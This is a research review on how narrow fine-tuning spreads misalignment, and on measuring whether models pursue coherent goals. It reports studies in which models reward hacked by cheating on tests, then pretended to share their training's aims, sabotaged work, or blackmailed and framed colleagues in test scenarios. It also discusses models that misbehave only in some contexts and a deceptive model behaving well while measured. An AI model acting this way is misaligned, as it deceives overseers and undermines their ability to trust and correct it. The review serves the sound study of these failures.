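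Their main test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values and on how coherent it is. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

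Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment on the standard questions. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on whether the request gave an innocent reason for the code.

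The effect was also uneven from the start. When the researchers changed the questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%. A model with a single new disposition should have given misaligned answers at about the same rate in both settings.

Other models vary a great deal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. For each model and dataset, they left out test items from the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ after it, they calculated the shift as

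Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually happened. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 77% gives a Δ of 0.425. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.197 and 0.236 for four others, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed.

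Some of these differences may have little to do with the models' dispositions. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the original ones fixed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters didn't modify one of the main routes that carry information between words, which may explain why almost nothing changed. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect lost competence. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset.

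After fine-tuning on insecure code, these models' average rate of misaligned answers on the original eight questions was 0.00. Yet discrimination, which those questions don't specifically test, had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning can evidently make two models equally bad on average while changing different behaviours in each. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

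### Why training may prefer a general solution

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, giving harmful answers only to medical questions, or a general one, giving harmful answers to all sorts of questions. Both fit a training set that contains only medical questions, just as seeking doors and seeking red things both fit mazes with red doors.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built clearer examples of emergent misalignment from datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions by their efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the parameters, and stable if the loss stays low when the parameters are slightly disturbed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff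 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach.

A small calculation shows how these properties could favour the general solution. Suppose every question has a shared feature s, medical questions also have a feature m, and the model's tendency to give a harmful answer is

h = a·s + b·m

The parameters a and b start at zero, and training pushes h towards 1 on medical questions, where s = 2 and m = 1. The narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 1. But gradient descent changes a twice as fast as b, so it reaches h = 1 at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The size of this solution, √(a² + b²), is about 0.45, compared with 1 for the narrow one. If the parameters are then moved by 10% of the solution's size in the worst direction, h on medical questions changes by 0.10, compared with 0.22 for the narrow solution. Without that disturbance, the gradient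 descent solution gives h = 0.8 on a question with nothing medical in it (s = 2, m = 0).

The spread would be smaller if medical questions had less in common with other questions. With s = 1 and m = 2, training would reach a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and h on other questions would be only 0.2. Adding harmless answers to ordinary questions would force a to be zero, so only the narrow solution would fit all the examples. Real networks have far more features and aren't linear, so the calculation can't predict the size of the effect in a language model. It does suggest checking whether harm falls as questions become less similar to the training data, and whether harmless examples confine it.

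Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule to look for narrower solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fitted the advice at least as well as others but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference, and the apparent gaps between runs shrank as they tested more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. However, changing the learning rate adds no evidence about how the model should answer other questions. The search therefore shows that training on this data didn't easily produce a narrow solution, but not how easily training on different data would.

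Even a model that learns the general solution doesn't necessarily have a general goal. A stronger tendency towards harmful answers, like the parameter a, could affect every topic without the model planning anything or aiming at any outcome.

### Spread falls with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether harm falls with distance from the training data. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a central point μ. For each of 822 test prompts with activation v, the distance was

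d = 1 − cos(v, μ)

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil ratings was −0.73. In the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

Distance measured before the harmful training was therefore a good guide to where harm would appear. The figure probably overstates how well it works for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and reported the layer with the highest correlation. The relationship did hold across many layers. When the researchers explicitly told models to be evil, the models also gave harmful answers, but the harm had almost no average correlation with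 distance (−0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models in the same comparison). Emergent misalignment therefore does not fit well with the idea that the model has simply switched to an evil character.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues, for instance, rewrote medical advice as answers inside Python functions, and insecure coding suggestions as ordinary advice. The code versions caused much less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5% across the comparisons. One reason may be that the test questions look like requests for advice.

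These findings also weaken the case for a single internal mechanism behind misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar directions in their activations, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and that removing such a direction reduced misalignment. Li and colleagues found a similar resemblance between medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. The general solution can therefore differ between datasets.

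Surface features can also make a change look deeper than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, so some of its apparent resistance had come from the length of the answers.

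### Models that misbehave only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues tested the calculation's other implication, that harmless examples confine harm rather than remove it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the standard questions twice, once as usual and once with instructions that made the answer look like part of a coding task.

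| Training data | How researchers asked the questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code | Standard | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code | As a coding task | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | As a coding task | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | With a mention of teaching | 0.3% | 7.1% |

The models that looked almost harmless on the standard questions still gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training mix. The average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

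The last row of the table revises the result of one of the original controls, in which models trained on insecure code for teaching had seemed harmless. When a question mentioned teaching, GPT-4o still seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 showed misalignment. Models trained on secure code showed almost none under the same conditions. The teaching purpose had prevented broad misalignment in both models but left a conditional form of it in GPT-4.1. A safety result for one model may therefore not hold even for a closely related one.

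The same pattern appeared in an experiment that mixed harmful examples with similar safe ones. Recipes for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other recipes were safe. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question about making money mentioned the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness, so a developer who relied on the usual tests would have missed the problem.

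Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in, but didn't quite remove the effect. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave hardly any misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions resembled coding tasks, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to either set of questions.

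Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts the model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to features of the context. Harmless data removes most of the first effect and less of the second. In the calculation above, a falls to zero while b remains.

Conditional misalignment occurs only in a narrow set of contexts, but in those contexts it affects many kinds of behaviour. After GPT-4o had learned to put poison in fish recipes, a mention of fishing also affected its answers to questions unrelated to food.

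### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Training can also cause harm even when every example in it is appropriate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of advice to keep data, which is good for a researcher whose results others want to check but bad for a company holding its app users' private data. They use the term "context confusion" for the transfer of good behaviour to a setting where it is wrong.

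The researchers built three datasets of about 1,000 training examples each. The first showed farmers and breeders choosing animals by sex, and its test questions were about equal treatment of men and women. The second contained recommendations to keep or share research data, and its test questions were about private data. The third described dangerous acts that really happen, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and its test questions were about people's physical safety. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models on each dataset. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers across the four models.

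| Test | Before training | After animal breeding | After research data | After dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 2.2% | 39.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Privacy | 1.5% | 6.0% | 21.7% | 6.9% |
| Physical safety | 15.0% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| Standard questions for emergent misalignment | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmless questions that look risky (XSTest) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
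| Harmless but tricky prompts (WildJailbreak) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Most of the harm appeared in the matching test, where rates ranged across models from 29.2% to 51.1% for gender equality and from 11.9% to 31.2% for privacy. The largest rise outside the matching test was in Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate on privacy rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after training on dangerous acts. On physical safety, both Llama models had high rates before training, so most of the average increase came from the Qwen models.

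The design favours this pattern to some extent, because the researchers wrote each test question to resemble a training question, so a match in structure usually came with a match in subject. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above those of the original models. The effect also appeared with an existing dataset. Models trained on 391 of its questions where the right answer is to choose one option over others were more likely to choose unfairly between groups of people than models trained on 391 random questions from the same dataset.

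The three datasets produced directions inside the models that were nearly at right angles to one another, whereas Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for bad advice. Training and test questions had similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed both sets of activations in similar ways. Reducing this similarity during training usually reduced the harm. These results fit the idea that the effects of training spread through whatever the training and test questions share, although here they spread much less far.

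Adding up to 4,000 general examples of safe behaviour did not reliably reduce misalignment on privacy questions, but adding 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions brought it back to about its original level. To write such examples, a developer first has to know which contexts are at risk.

### Reward hacking and safety training

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a similar problem, reward hacking, in the kind of training it uses for its own products. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program stop before any test can fail. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 paper, reports that Anthropic's model learned to reward hack in coding tasks with tools. In some tests, the model then behaved badly more generally, such as by pretending to share the aims of its training and sabotaging work.

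Anthropic then gave the model safety training with human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools over many steps. Anthropic's researchers called this context-dependent misalignment.

The mix of contexts in safety training matters because, on chat prompts, a model that behaves well only in chats gets as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Whether good behaviour carries over to agentic tasks depends on what those tasks share with chats. The earlier coding tasks had tied bad behaviour to tools and tests, which the chats mostly lacked. Safety training on agentic tasks would act directly on the bad behaviour that remained. Rao and colleagues mention another limit found in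 earlier research, that safety training acts mainly on the first words of a reply.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking in an openly available model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Their tests for misalignment included scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, at about the same time as the cheating began.

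Training a model to reward hack on one kind of task does not always make it reward hack much more on other kinds. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on similar coding problems it had not seen. The rate rose only slightly on a second set of software tasks and on written tasks without coding. The result for written tasks is hard to interpret because the model already cheated on them often.

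### How the wording of the training prompt changes what a model learns

The teaching examples showed that the same answers can have different effects depending on the request. Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as one that allows cheating on the tests in this exercise, and they leave it out when people use the model. Cheating during training then complies with the instruction, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it.

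In Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Jose and Stastny also found that it worked, since their inoculated models cheated but were otherwise about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. However, they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried giving the model the same message before the coding training, by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept to this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association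 between cheating and being a bad assistant. A model's stated view of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what else it will learn when training rewards that behaviour.

Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour tied to the added instruction. In the earlier calculation, the instruction would take the place of the medical feature m. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which 90 examples led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers in that format. In nine of ten inoculated runs, the persona almost disappeared. But when the researchers used the training instruction again, the persona returned in nearly 100% of answers. It also returned in many runs when they used an instruction with the opposite meaning, which suggests that the model had partly learned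 to react to particular words in the instruction rather than its meaning.

The source of the training answers also affected the rate of misalignment. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculating instruction while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to the standard questions were misaligned if the instruction was included with the questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and slightly different instructions no longer had any effect. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers together with the reasoning behind them, and 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned. The reasoning often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may work like a longer inoculating instruction.

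These results may explain part of Anthropic's success, because its models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Anthropic tested the models without the training instruction, so the 75–90% figure doesn't show how they would behave with it. Anthropic also tried rewriting the prompts afterwards and fine-tuning a model on the results, but this did not prevent misalignment.

### When the effect is broad and when it is narrow

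Training a model on one task often changes its behaviour on other tasks, but much more on some than on others. The effect tends to be broad when harmful examples make up all or nearly all of the training data, when they look like ordinary requests for advice and when nothing in them excuses the harm. It usually grows as the model fits those examples more closely. It is narrower when harmless examples show the model where the behaviour doesn't belong, or when the behaviour is appropriate in its original setting.

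Researchers agree less about which models are most affected. In the replication with 12 models, consistent misalignment appeared mostly in the largest sizes, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two studies used different models and tests, and size may matter less than how a model was trained before fine-tuning.

A narrow trigger can also lead to a wide range of harm. In conditional misalignment, a small cue led to many kinds of harm that the training data never contained, whereas in context confusion, models mostly repeated learned behaviour in a setting where it was wrong. A developer who finds that a model behaves badly only when it writes code still needs to test for other harmful behaviour while it writes code.

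## Measuring whether behaviour serves one goal

Fine-tuning experiments show how far a change in behaviour spreads, but not whether a model's actions in different tasks serve the same goal. Researchers who study this usually ask whether models are "coherent", but they use the word in at least three senses. A model may be called coherent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, if its preferences are consistent across questions, or if it pursues one objective in all its tasks. Only the third is the strong coherence whose likelihood DragonGod and Ruthenis dispute.

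### Three meanings of coherence

A model can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose an assistant always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Its answers never vary, but they form a cycle, so no ranking of drinks explains them, let alone one objective for all its tasks.

A second assistant ranks any outcomes it is asked about without contradicting itself. But when it books a trip, it chooses a different hotel on each attempt, and its choices are unrelated to the ranking. Its stated preferences are consistent, but its results are not repeatable, and its rankings and choices do not share an objective.

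A third model works only to increase the money in its own account. It varies its bids at random so that rivals can't predict them, and it tells each user it has the preferences that user would like to hear. Its results vary between attempts and its stated preferences conflict, even though everything it does serves that one goal.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the first property. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no aim at all. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

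error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The incoherence of the errors is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its results scatter around the right answer.

For example, a coding agent might have to fix a bug, with one test of the fix. A pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the target is 1. If the agent passes in 6 of 10 attempts, its average score is 0.6 and its average squared error is 0.4. The squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, the variance is 0.24, and the incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. With a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate as long as the agent fails at least once. An agent that passes 90% of the time therefore counts as more incoherent than one that passes 10% of the time.

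The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about topics such as self-preservation. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other versions gave similar results.

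In all of these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but much more incoherent. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is uncertain, rather than the cause of its inconsistent answers.

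Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence. If the coding agent's score were the average of four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, its bias would stay the same, and its incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.27. An agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent, while those on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became slightly more so. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. On both sets of questions, reasoning length predicted Qwen3's incoherence better than size did.

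### A network trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimiser, to see whether they would learn what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably. The optimiser looked for the lowest point b of the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a list of four numbers and A fixes the shape of a bowl that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of the optimiser, which took steps of a fixed length downhill. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to write out the next step as a series of digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

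Larger transformers got closer to b, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it.

The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than the figures suggest, because variance here means differences between starting points rather than between repeated runs. The transformers always wrote the most probable digit, so a second run from the same point would end in the same place. Suppose a model always stops halfway to the minimum, b. From b − 1 it ends at b − 0.5, and from b + 1 it ends at b + 0.5. The average end point is b, so the bias is zero and the incoherence is 1, although the model makes the same mistake every time. If the test starts surrounded the minimum, as the training starts did, some of the measured variance could come from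 this kind of consistent mistake.

### The dispute over what the study shows

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* first objects to the paper's definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, which the measure could also count as incoherence.

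The post also argues that the paper uses "incoherent" both for this technical measure and in its ordinary sense. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The same objection applies to a survey that Hägele and colleagues cite, in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey treated having a single utility function, which a thermostat does well on because it does so little, as the same property as having a consistent set of goals and not undermining oneself.

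Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that isn't enough to explain the main result, which another reader thought trivial for this reason. If a harder bug cuts the coding agent's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.3, its incoherence also falls to 0.3, so more mistakes can mean less incoherence. Another critic pointed out a different weakness in the comparison within each question, which is that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering them.

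Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied it and revised the wording, but defended the research. He considers the link with task length extremely robust. He claims only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. He would also prefer the almost perfect model to one whose errors are mostly bias, because any unwanted goal the first model pursued would probably differ between copies and over time.

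A defender of the paper gave a reasonable argument for this preference. A highly capable system with the wrong objective can usually identify the action that best serves that objective, so it should fail the same way each time. Variable failures are therefore some evidence that a system is confused rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. The critics reply that a deceptive model would behave well while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein says deception would appear as bias, but it can appear that way only in tests where the model misbehaves.

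Another limitation matters more for local objectives. The measure compares repeated attempts at the same question and then adds up the results, so it does not show whether errors in different tasks have a common aim. Suppose users want the fastest route and the healthiest shopping basket, but a model always gives them the shortest route and the cheapest basket. It pursues a different wrong goal in each task, but its incoherence is zero because it never varies. A model that pursued one wrong goal in both tasks with equal consistency would also score zero.

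### Preferences that fit one ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the second property by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

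They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

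This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice, compared with 25% expected from a model that chose at random for each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

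Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems. The models' choices cover many subjects, so they are more than a habit confined to one topic. But in the main experiment, the models only say which of two described outcomes is better. A model could have learned to answer such questions consistently, much as it learns consistent facts about geography, without using that ranking of outcomes when it plans a trip or writes a program. The open-ended questions test slightly more than this, but a model that names a painting is still making a statement about a hypothetical case.

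### Whether the preferences hold outside the original questions

The consistency also appears in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit.

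Rewording a choice can still change which option models pick. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two logically equivalent versions of a choice. The models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version and 68.8% of 1,640 responses to the other. A ranking that averages over presentations can fit well and still be a poor predictor of what a model will choose under one wording.

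Models differ in how much their choices depend on the setting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between sooner and later rewards in eight settings. Some models' share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between settings, while others' hardly changed.

Some framing effects may also come from models recognising a famous experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the safe option when the prompt didn't name the experiment, whether the text described gains or losses. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. The model may have been acting out the textbook result, so a large framing effect doesn't always mean that a model's ordinary choices are unstable.

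Preferences expressed as numbers give a stricter test than rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, the person should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. However, the answers are a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, which the model might get wrong even if its own preferences were consistent.

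Whether a model's preferences govern its actions is a separate question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes between stated preferences, which a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from its decisions in specific situations. These situations are often hypothetical. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, infers revealed preferences from 3,000 written moral dilemmas. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises an earlier study on the grounds that a hypothetical case is not a choice the model believes it is facing. It instead lets models choose between real tasks.

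The same paper reports two findings that count against a strong reading of *Utility Engineering*. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes they preferred as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. If all of a model's work served its ranking of outcomes, offering it a preferred outcome should normally make it try harder, provided that it believed the offer and wasn't already trying as hard as it could.

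### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, then GD is 0.5. A weak model can have a GD of 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

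To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one test, a model had to find the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. The researchers then simulated how well it would build towers if it measured every block with the same accuracy. Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or to build the towers despite random disturbances.

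Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then started building. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 cm, while the typical error on blocks of that height was about 1 cm. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully.

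This is behavioural evidence of partial optimisation, since the models had a better procedure available and often didn't use it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all the tasks involved blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to current agents.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. But consistent effort doesn't show that a model has one goal across tasks, because it could pursue each stated goal with full effort and drop it when the task ended. A low score is also ambiguous, because the test measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly.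 A model that cuts corners in every task might be pursuing brevity or speed as a common goal, or it might just have a habit of stopping early.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent may also begin with the right goal and gradually lose it. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated this "goal drift" in agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Some agents encountered competing goals, and others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to their main one. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others.

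More recent agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and they mostly kept to that goal when other messages pushed them towards different ones. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the original goal. An agent's tendency to prioritise higher-ranking instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

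These results suggest that the context supplies much of an agent's goal, which fits with local objectives, but they don't rule out a global objective. An agent might reasonably take the earlier trades as evidence of what its employer wanted, and change its trading because it still aims to serve that employer. Conversely, an agent that keeps one goal through 100,000 tokens has shown persistence only within that task, and might pursue an unrelated goal in the next.

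### What a test for a global objective would need

A test would have to vary the task while holding the underlying trade-off fixed. For example, researchers could ask a model to plan a journey, arrange a repair and order a delivery, and measure how much of the user's money it will spend in each task to save the user an hour. The user, and what the user would do with the hour, should be the same each time. The requests should not say how much an hour is worth, because an obedient model would apply a stated value in every task, whatever its own goals.

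Repeating each task would separate random variation from differences between tasks. Suppose three attempts at planning a journey imply prices of £19, £20 and £21 an hour, while three attempts at arranging a repair imply £4, £5 and £6. The variance within each task is about 0.67 and the variance between the two averages is 56.25, so about 99% of the total variance comes from the change of task. Someone who looked only at the variation within each task would think the model was consistent.

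Prices could also differ because the model misjudges how long repairs take. Researchers could check this by asking it for the repair times separately, as Everitt and colleagues did when they tested each ability on its own. Researchers would also need to vary the wording and the order of the options, and avoid scenarios that resemble well-known experiments. The choices should have real consequences where possible.

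Equal prices would not establish a global objective, because the model might have learned a conventional value for an hour of someone's time. Unequal prices would not rule one out either, since a model that seeks approval in everything it does might spend freely on journeys and sparingly on repairs because users approve of that. Researchers therefore have to specify which objective they are testing for and vary how well an action serves it, while keeping the stated task the same.

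To test for approval-seeking, researchers could tell the model in half of the runs that nobody will see or rate its work. If the model seeks approval in everything it does, it should then put less effort into block-building, translation and research, even though its instructions and abilities haven't changed. If its effort falls only in conversation, approval is at most a local objective.

Such a test depends on the model believing what it is told. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations, because a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully. In the approval test, researchers could check whether the model represents the work as unseen.

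## How partial and local optimisers fail

No experiment has yet settled whether a large model has a global objective, but developers can still work out how a partial or local optimiser is likely to fail. It may have learned no useful response to a situation, or it may competently pursue a goal that matched the reward only in training. It may pursue its task's goal so hard that it damages things the goal leaves out. It may also behave well in one context and badly in another, because the change of context activates a different habit or goal.

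### Incompetence outside the trained region

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes incompetence from pursuing the wrong goal, using two policies in a small grid world. The first had memorised the moves from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the start. The second had learned to reach the square where the goal usually was, and it still walked there reliably after the researchers moved the goal. Both failed at the task, but only the second behaved as if it had a goal.

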